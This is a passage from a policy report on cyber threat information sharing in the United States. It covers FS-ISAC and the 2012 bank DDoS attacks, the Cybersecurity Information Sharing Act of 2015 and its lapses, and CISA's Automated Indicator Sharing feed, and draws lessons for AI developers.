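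SecurityWeek cites measurements by Keynote Systems, a company that monitored the banks' websites. The sites responded 94.86% of the time during the first wave and 97.21% of the time in one week of the second, in January 2013, so failures fell by almost half. SecurityWeek calls this "empirical proof" that sharing worked, which is too strong. It compares a whole wave with a single week, and the banks could have bought more capacity in between. The attackers had also changed their targets. According to Arbor Networks, a company that sells protection against such attacks, the attackers hit one or two of the largest banks at a time in September and three to five banks, including regional ones, in December.

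Schwartz argued in *Laws Can't Save Banks From DDoS Attacks* that a proposed law to promote threat sharing would do little to help. A list of addresses doesn't give a bank a connection big enough to absorb a flood, but it helps the bank's internet provider filter the traffic before it arrives. Sharing probably shortened the time each new victim needed to work out a defense, and the large banks in Nelson's group believed they had completely repelled an attack in late November. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from FS-ISAC, because internet providers, security companies and private trust groups were exchanging the same kind of information.

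The attacks were also an easy test of banks' willingness to share information. The attackers usually named their targets in advance, and customers could see that a website was down, so a bank gave away little by telling its competitors about an attack. It would have much more to lose by disclosing a theft of customer data.

### Soltra

The problems with email were a reason to automate sharing. Johnson testified that FS-ISAC had started work on an automated repository of threat indicators around the time the attacks escalated, more than 18 months before March 2014. It was meant to let one bank's software send a malicious address directly to another's. This requires a common format for describing threats, called STIX, and a common way of transmitting those descriptions, called TAXII. In December 2014 Phyllis Schneck of the Department of Homeland Security told a Senate committee that the two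 were helping banks block denial-of-service attacks, according to Advisen's *US deepens data sharing with banks to deflect cyber threats* (2014).

By then FS-ISAC had turned its project into a company. It launched Soltra in 2014 with the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which settles most US securities trades, to offer the software to other industries. The partners sold Soltra to NC4, a security company, in 2016. Their reasons are less clear. They may have sold it because developing software for many industries is a different business from running an exchange for members, or because the government introduced a free service that year that used the same two standards. FS-ISAC's filing for 2016 records a loss of $1.2 million on sales of assets, which may include Soltra.

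The center still needed such software after the sale, and in 2024 it paid a contractor, Cyware Labs, $1.14 million for its intelligence platform. Soltra's history suggests that a center can rely on automated sharing without owning the technology, and that even a rich center may struggle to run that technology as a business.

### Why banks share

Pressure from regulators is one explanation for the center's success. In November 2014 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US bank regulators coordinate, recommended that institutions of all sizes join FS-ISAC. A bank's examiners can ask whether it followed such advice, so joining is slightly less voluntary for a bank than for a food company. Nelson said over 4,500 community institutions had joined since 2014. But the center already had thousands of members before the recommendation, and Johnson gives much of the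 credit to the American Bankers Association, his employer. Regulators can also get a bank to join more easily than to post anything. Lawyers at Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) think regulators may come to favor participation in Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in which the Treasury has a role.

Banks also have reason to fear each other's losses. They owe each other money, use the same payment systems and depend on the public's belief that deposits are safe. Hausken's model predicts more sharing among firms connected in this way. Banks have gone well beyond sharing warnings. After a series of exercises with the government, they set up Sheltered Harbor in 2016. Its members store copies of account data in a common format, so that if an attack disables one bank, its customers can reach their balances through another. By April 2018 its members held more than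 69% of US retail bank deposit accounts. Competitors probably would not have agreed to this unless they expected one bank's failure to hurt the rest.

Banks also see little point in competing on fraud prevention. Customers rarely choose a bank for its skill at spotting fake wire transfers, and a gang that robs one bank's customers will try the next bank's. Smocer (2012) told Congress about a task force that FS-ISAC had led against criminals who take over business customers' accounts. American Banker contrasts banks' willingness to tell rivals how an attack got through with a conference at which bankers thought it impossible to agree on size categories for small-business customers. Each bank considered its own definition a competitive advantage.

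Large banks pay higher dues, which help fund services for small ones. In return, they get most of the say over how the center is run and some protection against trouble that starts at a smaller bank. Small banks benefit from the large ones' experience. In 2012, the attackers began with the biggest institutions, so regional banks had a chance to learn from them before being attacked themselves. The public filings do not break down revenue by tier, so the size of this subsidy is unknown.

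### Members who only receive

The tiers don't require a member to contribute anything. Liu and colleagues, who proposed an insurance plan for members, argue that free-riding is common at FS-ISAC because sharing is voluntary. They point to Heartland Payment Systems, a member that announced a large theft of card data in January 2009. The method resembled an earlier attack on the retailer TJX, and they think Heartland could have been on guard if it had known more about that attack. Membership did not protect Heartland, but one case is little evidence of how many members share.

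The center has responded to this criticism by reporting growth. Nelson told the Senate that discussion and participation in the community banks' circle rose by 24% in 2017. The 60% increase in the headline of The Asian Banker's *Supply Chain and Ransomware Threats Drove 60% Increase in Global Cyber Intelligence* refers to sharing among member firms. Neither figure refutes the criticism, because a few active members could account for all the growth. The percentage of members that posted anything in a given year would be more useful.

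FS-ISAC members that never share reports can still make the others safer. A credit union with two technical staff may never discover a new attack, but it can block one that a large bank reports. If the credit union would otherwise have become a way into the payment system, the large bank benefits too. This kind of free-riding does little damage as long as enough large banks keep reporting. A large bank that finds something and keeps quiet is more worrying.

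### AI-enabled threats

FS-ISAC's work on AI has so far been largely guidance. By late 2024 it had published a guide to deepfakes, synthetic recordings or images that imitate a real person. A criminal can use one to pose as an executive and order a payment. In 2025 FS-ISAC's AI Risk Working Group added a paper on the future use of AI, and other publications covered AI in cyber defense. The center also began a program with Google that speeds up action on members' reports of fraud and scams on Google's platforms, whether or not AI was involved.

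When Valerie Abend became chief executive in September 2025, she asked more than 200 members and partners about their concerns. They mentioned AI, but worried most about the technology companies that the whole sector depends on, and the center made this the theme of its work for 2026. The two concerns may merge as banks build more of their services on a few AI models. FS-ISAC already gives major suppliers such as Akamai and Google Cloud a direct channel to its members during an incident. An AI developer could use a similar channel to tell thousands of banks at once that a model had started to misread loan applications.

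### What AI developers have in common with banks

AI developers share the banks' interest in stopping criminals, who can move from one developer to the next much as a fraud gang moves between banks. The largest developers can also afford a center that serves smaller companies, and they already fund the Frontier Model Forum.

AI developers' losses are less closely linked than banks' losses. A serious accident at one developer might bring regulation or public anger on all of them, but it would not drain another developer's accounts, and some customers would simply switch to a competitor. A developer that describes a fault in its model also reveals more than a bank that describes a fraud. American AI developers have no equivalent of the bank examiner, who visits regularly and can ask why a bank hasn't joined FS-ISAC. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in its own model may also be the only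 one who knows about it, whereas anyone could see that a bank's website was down in 2012.

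## The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

When American banks shared details of the 2012 attacks, no federal statute protected them from lawsuits over what they shared. The House passed a bill to provide such protection, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, in 2012 and again in 2013, but the Senate never voted on it. In December 2015, President Obama signed a later bill, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), as part of a large spending law. The Act allows companies to share certain security information with each other and with the government, and gives them several legal protections when they do. Sharing is voluntary. Lawyers often call the law "CISA 2015", which is easily confused with CISA, the agency.

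### Legal fears before 2015

Privacy law was the companies' most technical worry. Federal wiretap law makes it a crime to intercept the contents of other people's communications, with exceptions for consent and for providers that are protecting their own property. A bank that scans mail sent to its employees can usually get their consent. An internet provider that inspects its customers' traffic for signs of an attack on another network is less clearly exempt, because it is protecting somebody else. The related Stored Communications Act limits what companies that carry the public's messages may hand over, especially to the government.

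A firm that shared threat information could also create evidence against itself. If Bank A reported that intruders had exploited a weakness in its network, and customers later lost money through the same weakness, their lawyers could cite the report to show that the bank had known about it. A false alarm might also lead to a lawsuit, such as one from a business whose legitimate mail server was added to blocklists as a result.

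The 2002 law on critical infrastructure information had eased companies' worry about public records only for information they submitted to the Department of Homeland Security. They also still feared antitrust law.

### The 2014 antitrust statement

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, responded to this fear in a joint policy statement on April 10, 2014. They said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

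Information exchanges between competitors can be a problem because firms that know each other's prices or plans find it easier to stop competing. When the two agencies examine an exchange, they consider whether it makes firms more able or more inclined to raise prices, or to cut output, quality, service or innovation. The Justice Department said in its announcement that threat information is very different from information about prices, output or business plans because it is typically technical and limited in kind.

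The department had already taken this position in October 2000, when it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge the institute's proposal for exchanging security information, including details of attacks as they happened. The proposal barred discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. On the day of the 2014 statement, the head of the Antitrust Division told reporters in *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing* that the matter was "an antitrust no-brainer" as long as companies avoided subjects such as pricing and output.

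More than two years after the letter to the institute, two ISACs told GAO that their members feared antitrust prosecution. The members may not have known about the letter, or a letter to someone else may not have reassured them.

Lawyers differed on how much the new statement would help. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock to Cybersecurity* (2014), a law firm's note to clients, welcomed it for giving infrastructure companies the clarity they needed. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014), from another firm, was more doubtful, pointing out that the statement did not offer the liability protection that was a main reason companies had supported some of the bills in Congress. Braverman's *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014) observed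 that it also left liability under privacy laws unchanged. A statement of enforcement policy also can't stop a private company from bringing an antitrust suit, or a later administration from changing the policy.

### What the Act covers

The 2015 Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", so a company's lawyer has to start with those two definitions. Congress has since moved them to section 650 of the same title of the US Code, according to the current text of the Act on GovInfo, the government's online publishing service.

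A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

| Item in the definition | Example |
|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | Addresses from which someone is probing a water utility's network |
| A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | The steps by which an intruder got around a login page |
| A vulnerability | The flaw in the image-reading code that many manufacturers copied |
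| A method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in | The fake payroll email sent to Bank A |
| Malicious command and control | The domain names that Conficker's machines contacted for instructions |
| Actual or potential harm from an incident | A description of the customer records a thief copied |

Any other attribute of a threat also counts, unless another law forbids its disclosure. The legal term is therefore much broader than what security staff usually mean by an indicator. It covers attackers' methods, vulnerabilities and at least part of an incident account, all of which firms have been most reluctant to share. The word "necessary" limits the definition, so a bank could hardly claim that a month of its mail records was an indicator because three malicious addresses appeared in them.

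Much of the list depends on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. Congress defined this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects. It also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, which could matter to AI developers whose users break the rules without attacking any computer.

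A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure, signature or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Bank A's rule for blocking the fake payroll emails is one, and the bank may share it. The definition excludes measures that destroy, disable, substantially harm or give unauthorized access to someone else's system without consent, so the Act doesn't protect Bank A if it shares a program that breaks into the phishing server and wipes it.

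### One address under the Act

One of the three addresses that Bank A posted could belong to a dentist whose mailbox the criminals had hijacked, and it could contain her full name.

Under the Act, Bank A may share an indicator with any other company and with local, state and federal government, even if it doesn't belong to an ISAC. It must do so for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. Warning other banks about the address qualifies, but selling it to a marketing company would not. The address counts as an indicator because it helps identify a method of tricking employees into giving up their passwords.

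Before sharing the indicator, Bank A must remove any information that it knows to be personal and that isn't directly related to the threat, either by having someone review the indicator or by using software set up for the task. The names of the employees who received the emails don't help other banks filter mail, so Bank A has to take them out. The dentist's name can stay because it is part of the address that the other banks need to block, so several dozen banks now have her name on a list of malicious senders even though she has done nothing wrong.

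Bank B has to protect the address against unauthorized access and comply with any lawful restriction Bank A placed on it. As worded, this requirement could cover a Traffic Light Protocol label.

Suppose the dentist discovers that banks are rejecting her emails and sues Bank A. If Bank A followed the Act's rules, the court must promptly dismiss the case. The Act authorizes sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so Bank A doesn't have to work out whether a wiretap or privacy statute would have forbidden the sharing. The Act also overrides state laws that restrict such sharing. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls these two provisions critical to companies' confidence that they could share without facing ruinous litigation.

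The protection from lawsuits also covers a company that monitors its own systems for threats, or someone else's with written consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a summary for members of Congress, lists protective actions among the activities protected from lawsuits. But the Act's liability section names only monitoring and the sharing or receipt of information. Another section authorizes companies to operate defensive measures but does not require courts to dismiss lawsuits over them. Bank B might therefore be slightly more exposed to a lawsuit for blocking the dentist's mail than Bank A was for posting her address.

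The Act limits the banks' legal risk from sharing information about a breach, but it doesn't protect either bank from liability for the security failure itself. If a thief used one of the stolen passwords to copy customer records, the customers could still sue Bank A for carelessness.

The Act also doesn't require Bank B to do anything with the address. Congress specified that it creates no duty to share information, warn others, or act on information received. This partly answers the companies that asked in 2003 who would be to blame if nobody acted on a warning. The Act adds no new grounds for blaming the recipient, but it leaves any existing duties under other laws in place.

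If Bank A also wants to send an indicator to the government electronically and keep its protection from lawsuits, it generally has to use the process that the Department of Homeland Security set up, which includes an automated feed. There are exceptions for talking to its own regulator about a threat and for following up on an indicator it has already shared. People in trust groups are used to working through personal contacts, but an analyst who just emails the address to an FBI agent she knows may leave the bank without that protection.

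The antitrust exemption also matters because Bank A and Bank B compete for customers. Private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange an indicator or a defensive measure for a cybersecurity purpose, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Unlike the 2014 statement, the exemption binds courts and private plaintiffs. The Act still doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans. If the two banks agreed during the same call to drop the payroll company the criminals had imitated, the exemption wouldn't cover that boycott.

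Once a federal agency has the address, nobody can obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act or a state equivalent. Bank A keeps any attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection that applied to the information. Federal, state and local governments may not use the address to regulate the bank's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. However, a regulator with authority over cybersecurity may use what it learns to develop or carry out rules on protecting computer systems, and a bank examiner can still ask Bank A about the incident directly.

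The Act reduces the legal risks of disclosure, but it does little to prevent embarrassment or the loss of a competitive advantage. It also slightly increases the staff time needed, because someone has to check for personal data and choose the right channel.

### Privacy objections and later reviews

According to the Congressional Research Service, the main concerns in the 2015 debate were the privacy of people whose information the program might collect and the limits on what the government could do with it. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon cast the only vote against the bill in the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said that without adequate privacy protections, it was "a surveillance bill by another name".

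The Act's text gave critics some grounds for concern. A company has to remove only what it *knows* to be personal and unrelated to the threat, so it can leave in whatever it isn't sure about. The Department of Homeland Security passes what it receives to other agencies. The Act's list of "appropriate Federal entities", as reproduced by GovInfo, includes the Departments of Defense and Justice and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of Defense, and two years before the Act passed, Edward Snowden had revealed that it was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

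The government may also use indicators for purposes other than computer security: to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children from serious threats, and to investigate crimes such as identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Information a company shared to stop a phishing campaign could therefore be used in an unrelated criminal case.

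Supporters could reply that companies choose whether to share, that the Act covers only the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and that the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice had to issue guidance on protecting civil liberties. Congress also required regular reviews by inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent reviews have found no personal information shared in violation of the Act.

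This is only partly reassuring. The reviewers applied the Act's own standard, under which sharing the dentist's name would not have been a violation. Government agencies also supply most of the indicators in the automated feed, so a clean record may be weak evidence of what would happen if companies contributed on a large scale.

### Expiry and extensions

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years. This was meant to prompt debate over the liability protections and keep the law up to date while protecting civil liberties, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Since September 2025 the Act has instead depended on short extensions attached to spending bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the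 dates of the lapses, citing CISA's guidance:

| Dates | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | The Act ran for its original term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | The Act lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | The bill that ended a government shutdown extended it |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | The Act lapsed again |
| February 3 to September 30, 2026 | An annual spending law extended it |
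| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | A stopgap spending law extended it |

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported the move to December 11, the current expiry date.

A lapse in the Act doesn't make sharing illegal, but it removes the Act's protections for new sharing, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* explained to clients during the 2025 gap. The firm advised companies to involve their lawyers, record their reasons for sharing and reread their existing agreements. Information shared before the Act expired stayed protected, because Congress had provided for that in the original text.

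The law that President Trump signed on February 3, 2026 renewed the Act retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to Wiley Rein. A company that had shared indicators during the gaps was therefore covered. But it couldn't have known at the time that this would happen, and a cautious lawyer in October 2025 would have had to assume that Congress might never renew the Act.

### What happened to sharing

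Before the Act first expired, trade groups that supported it warned Congress that businesses might share less information without it, for fear of legal exposure. SIFMA (2025), a securities industry association, published their letter in September. The Congressional Research Service has written that without the Act's authorizations, information exchange and even the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse."

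CNAS, which wants the Act made permanent, says that sharing continued in the autumn of 2025 but that uncertainty slowed it. The chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC noticed that companies were less willing to share with the federal government. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance said that companies were consulting lawyers more before they shared. The alliance had signed the September letter, so its account is not disinterested, but extra legal review is to be expected when legal protection disappears.

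Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat information, had a different impression. He told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Daniel also wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from expanding their sharing.

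None of these accounts counts what companies shared before, during and after a lapse, so the size of any effect is unknown. The timing of the lapses would also make it hard to measure. The 2025 lapse coincided with a government shutdown, so the decrease the health center noticed in information from federal agencies could have been due to absent staff as much as to missing legal protections. Daniel attributes a longer decline in CISA's alerts to cuts in money and personnel. The 2026 lapse lasted only a few days, too short for most companies to change their habits.

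Even a good measurement would have been hard to interpret. Companies may have kept sharing because they had contracts with each other or expected Congress to restore the protections. The 2014 antitrust statement and the 2002 law on infrastructure information also remained available. The lapses suggest that established exchanges can survive for several weeks without the Act, partly because of trust and habit, but they don't prove that the Act was unnecessary.

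Daniel's remark about newcomers matters more for AI developers. A bank that has posted indicators for a decade already has procedures, contacts and some idea of what its lawyers will allow. An AI company deciding whether to share for the first time has none of these, and a law that might expire in a few weeks gives it little reason to develop them.

Evidence that the Act helped while it was in force is also indirect. Wiley Rein credits it with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. The firm cites Brett Leatherman, an FBI official who praised the companies for inviting the bureau's technical teams to help. Leatherman's quoted remarks show that cooperation was valuable, but not that the companies would have refused it without the Act.

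### The dispute over renewal

A long-term renewal has support in both parties. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035, one of them without changes. In 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill by its Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, that would extend the Act for the same period with some amendments. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked for a simple extension.

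The main obstacle to long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee. He told Roll Call that he would support renewal if Congress adopted his amendment to stop the government from trying to restrict speech, for instance by "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". Paul objects to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's efforts during the Biden administration to influence how social media companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed on free speech and said it had ended the work, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

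Peters accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, CISA. The Act gave the agency no authority over social media posts, and its definition of a cybersecurity threat already excludes protected speech. But Paul's amendment concerns government pressure on companies, which that definition doesn't address. Paul may understand the difference and be using a popular law with a deadline as leverage to win a restriction that he might not get through Congress by itself.

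Supporters have tried to bypass him by using the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House approved its version, which would extend the Act for ten years, on July 22, 2026. The Senate's version has no such provision, and a procedural vote on it failed on July 14. On November 1, 35 business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, wrote to the leaders of the two armed services committees, asking them to keep the House's extension in the final bill.

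The groups argued that advanced AI systems can now find and exploit vulnerabilities so fast that defenders have much less time to react, and that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". The point about speed is strong, because an extra day of legal review does more harm if attackers need only hours. The events of 2025 give less support to the claim that sharing depends on the Act.

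Supporters of renewal also disagree about how long it should last. CNAS argues that the expiry date has produced uncertainty instead of reform, and that Congress could review a permanent law through hearings and amendments. Daniel prefers a medium-term extension of the current text, which would give lawmakers time to update it for AI. GAO told Congress on November 20 that experts favored a long-term renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times.

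Congress could also require security firms, cloud providers or operators of critical infrastructure to share some information, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring certain organizations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. That law is meant to complement the 2015 Act.

By the end of November, Congress had not passed the spending bills needed to keep the government open after December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap bill was the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested funding the government through March 31, and some Democrats wanted a deadline in February. If lawmakers extend the 2015 Act in that bill, as they did in the last one, companies will keep its protections for another two or three months.

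## Government-run exchanges after 2015

The 2015 Act required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a channel for companies to send threat indicators to the government electronically. The department was already working on one under older powers, according to the Congressional Research Service, and opened it in March 2016 as Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). CISA runs the feed, which is free and open to foreign organizations, and the Act protects companies that use it properly. The record of AIS therefore gives some idea of how much companies share once a government has removed the fees and much of the legal risk.

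### How the feed works

To send the government the address of the dentist's hijacked mailbox, Bank A first needs signed terms of use, a connection agreement, software that can exchange data with CISA's server, and a digital certificate that costs about $200, according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021). The bank describes the address in STIX and sends it by TAXII, the standards FS-ISAC used for Soltra. A bank without the software can use a web form or email, but an analyst then has to process the submission. The bank can also submit through an ISAC that takes part in the feed.

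CISA's software checks the format of each submission and searches it for possible personal information, which might include the dentist's name. Under DHS and DOJ's *Final Procedures Related to the Receipt of Cyber Threat Indicators* (2021), the system would then hold back the address, and anything in the submission that refers to it, until a person had reviewed it. Everything else would go out immediately. The reviewer applies the same test as Bank A did, so the dentist's name would probably stay.

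CISA hides Bank A's identity unless the bank agrees to reveal it. If another agency wants to contact the bank, the department passes on the request and asks for consent. Since the AIS 2.0 upgrade in March 2022, each anonymous contributor has had its own pseudonym, so Bank B can now tell whether two reports came from the same source. CISA also adds a score showing how far other sources confirm an indicator.

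The feed has three versions: one for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for critical infrastructure companies that have signed a separate agreement. If Bank A labels the address GREEN under the Traffic Light Protocol, all participants receive it. If it chooses AMBER, only federal agencies do, so a cautious bank may warn the government but not Bank B. Security companies can pass what they receive to their customers, so the feed also protects organizations that don't participate in it.

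As of 2021, the feed did not accept the STIX record type for incidents. It could carry reports containing indicators, but it had no standard way to describe what had gone wrong at a company, so the hospital whose AI system left out a drug allergy would have had nothing to submit.

### Many recipients, few contributors

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviews the feed every two years. Most of the figures below come from its report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The 2016 indicator count comes from its earlier report *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

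| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Nearly 180,000 | 30 | 74 |
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 |

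These totals overstate how much information the feed carried. They add its versions together, so an indicator that went to both federal agencies and the general feed counts twice.

Only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018. The economic models would predict free-riding on this scale. It happened while the Act's legal protections were fully in force, so fear of lawsuits can't have been the only obstacle. Companies may have preferred to share with their ISACs, and some participants had little ability to contribute. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) describes small companies and agencies that could email a report but lacked the staff to convert it into the feed's format.

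Recipients were not very satisfied either. For the 2020 audit, the inspector general asked 17 participants about the indicators, and 11 said the indicators lacked the context needed to decide what to do. If Bank B receives only an address, it can't tell why the address is suspicious or whether the attacker still uses it. Six participants had to add information from other sources, though five called the program effective or helpful. Participants interviewed for the 2022 audit also complained of false alarms, including indicators that turned out to be harmless. CISA responded by improving its list of addresses known to be safe.

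CISA agreed with all four recommendations in the 2020 audit. It promised clearer instructions for contributors and said it was testing feeds with more context. But the program had no dedicated staff in 2017 or 2018. Its manager spent half her time on it in 2017 and a fifth in 2018.

Two years later, DHS OIG could not verify how many indicators CISA had shared, because CISA staff had no direct access to the databases and supplied contradictory documents. CISA again agreed with the recommendations and pointed to AIS 2.0 and its new indicator scores. OIG accepted the upgrade but noted that the scores did not help with counting indicators.

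### The fall and the rebound

The 2024 audit found that the number of indicators in the federal collection fell from 9,484,158 in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The number fell mainly because one federal agency left. That agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into the feed. The inspector general did not name it.

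The auditors also blamed CISA for failing to recruit and keep contributors. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* says the agency stopped promoting the feed in May 2022 without explanation, and the auditors tried unsuccessfully to interview its senior leaders about this. The halt in promotion can't explain most of the losses, because the number of participants had already halved between 2020 and 2021. CISA agreed to develop a recruitment strategy and said it was having the whole service evaluated.

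The rebound in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and automatically passed on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million, not much more than in 2023. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the feed as carrying mainly government indicators, which was not true of 2024.

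This makes the feed fragile, but the platform's contribution also suggests a way around free-riding. Once its customers had connected their systems, nobody had to decide whether to share each address. That works for information that software can collect and clean, but it would not work for an account of a break-in, which somebody has to write and a lawyer will want to review.

The feed costs about $1 million a month to run. DHS OIG asked 135 participants for feedback for its 2025 audit, and only 10 responded, none of them federal agencies. Those 10 found the feed useful, but participants who liked it may have been more willing to answer. CISA said it had no immediate plans to close the service, even if the 2015 Act expired, and promised to finish weighing the feed's costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. It also planned to make the feed part of a broader platform with information better suited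 to each recipient.

### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

In August 2021, CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative to do work that an automated feed can't. It began with invited companies that run or protect large parts of the internet, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Verizon. Their specialists exchange information with officials in shared chat channels and help plan the response to major attacks. The collaborative resembles the Conficker Working Group, except that a government agency chooses the members and sets the agenda.

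The first big test came in December 2021, when the public learned of a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that many programs use to keep records of their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. Within days, CISA used the Collaborative to bring company leaders together and compare what they knew about the attacks. It also published a list of affected products that outsiders could add to. This probably saved companies a lot of duplicate work, though how many break-ins it prevented is hard to say. As with Conficker, the flaw was already public, so sharing was fairly easy.

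According to The Record, several unnamed participants later told Politico that the Collaborative was "hampered by mismanagement", slow to act on tips and short of technical experts. In June 2024, an advisory committee called on CISA to make changes.

Choosing members is also difficult, because a few large technology companies can act quickly but don't represent the hospitals and towns that attackers often target. CISA has since admitted many more organizations, and members of a larger group have less reason to speak frankly. The Collaborative's purpose has also widened from emergencies to general planning and guidance, including a playbook on AI security incidents, so members may be less sure what to contribute.

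### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

Companies also need to discuss less urgent matters with officials, such as which failures would be hardest to recover from. From 2006 they could do this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to hold public meetings and open their records. The Department of Homeland Security exempted CIPAC from this law, so a utility could describe a weakness to officials and other companies in private.

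DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025, which angered experts and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). Companies also began organizing without the government. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, May 2026) describes the new Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cybersecurity crisis.

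By early July 2026 the department had created a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the four types of councils it will have. Three are for single sectors, regions, and problems that affect several sectors. The fourth is for industries that don't fit the traditional sectors, and it might suit AI developers. The framework will last two years unless the secretary of homeland security extends it.

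The new charter omits the liability protections that companies had valued most in CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Executives had relied on those protections to discuss incidents without worrying about antitrust law or regulators. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government must address the legal risks that keep companies from talking about sensitive incidents.

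How much protection CIPAC gave companies is debatable. The department could close a meeting to the public, but only Congress can exempt companies from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for exchanges of threat indicators. That exemption may not cover a general discussion of, for example, which suppliers an industry depends on too heavily. Companies that felt safe in CIPAC may say less in ANCHOR-CI, even if their legal position has changed less than they think.

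### Fewer people at CISA

CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that the agency was still recovering from the cuts in October 2026 while promising closer partnerships with industry. Its acting chief then made partnerships one of the agency's operational priorities in a memo, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*.

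The agency is also changing whom it hires. Geller (2026), in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, quotes the acting chief as saying, "I need people that can pivot from day to day". Hiring generalists makes sense for a smaller agency that has to move staff between emergencies. But recipients of the automated feed had already told CISA that they struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their sector, and generalists are less able to help them do so. New employees will also have to build relationships with companies that trusted their predecessors.

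### Britain and the European Union

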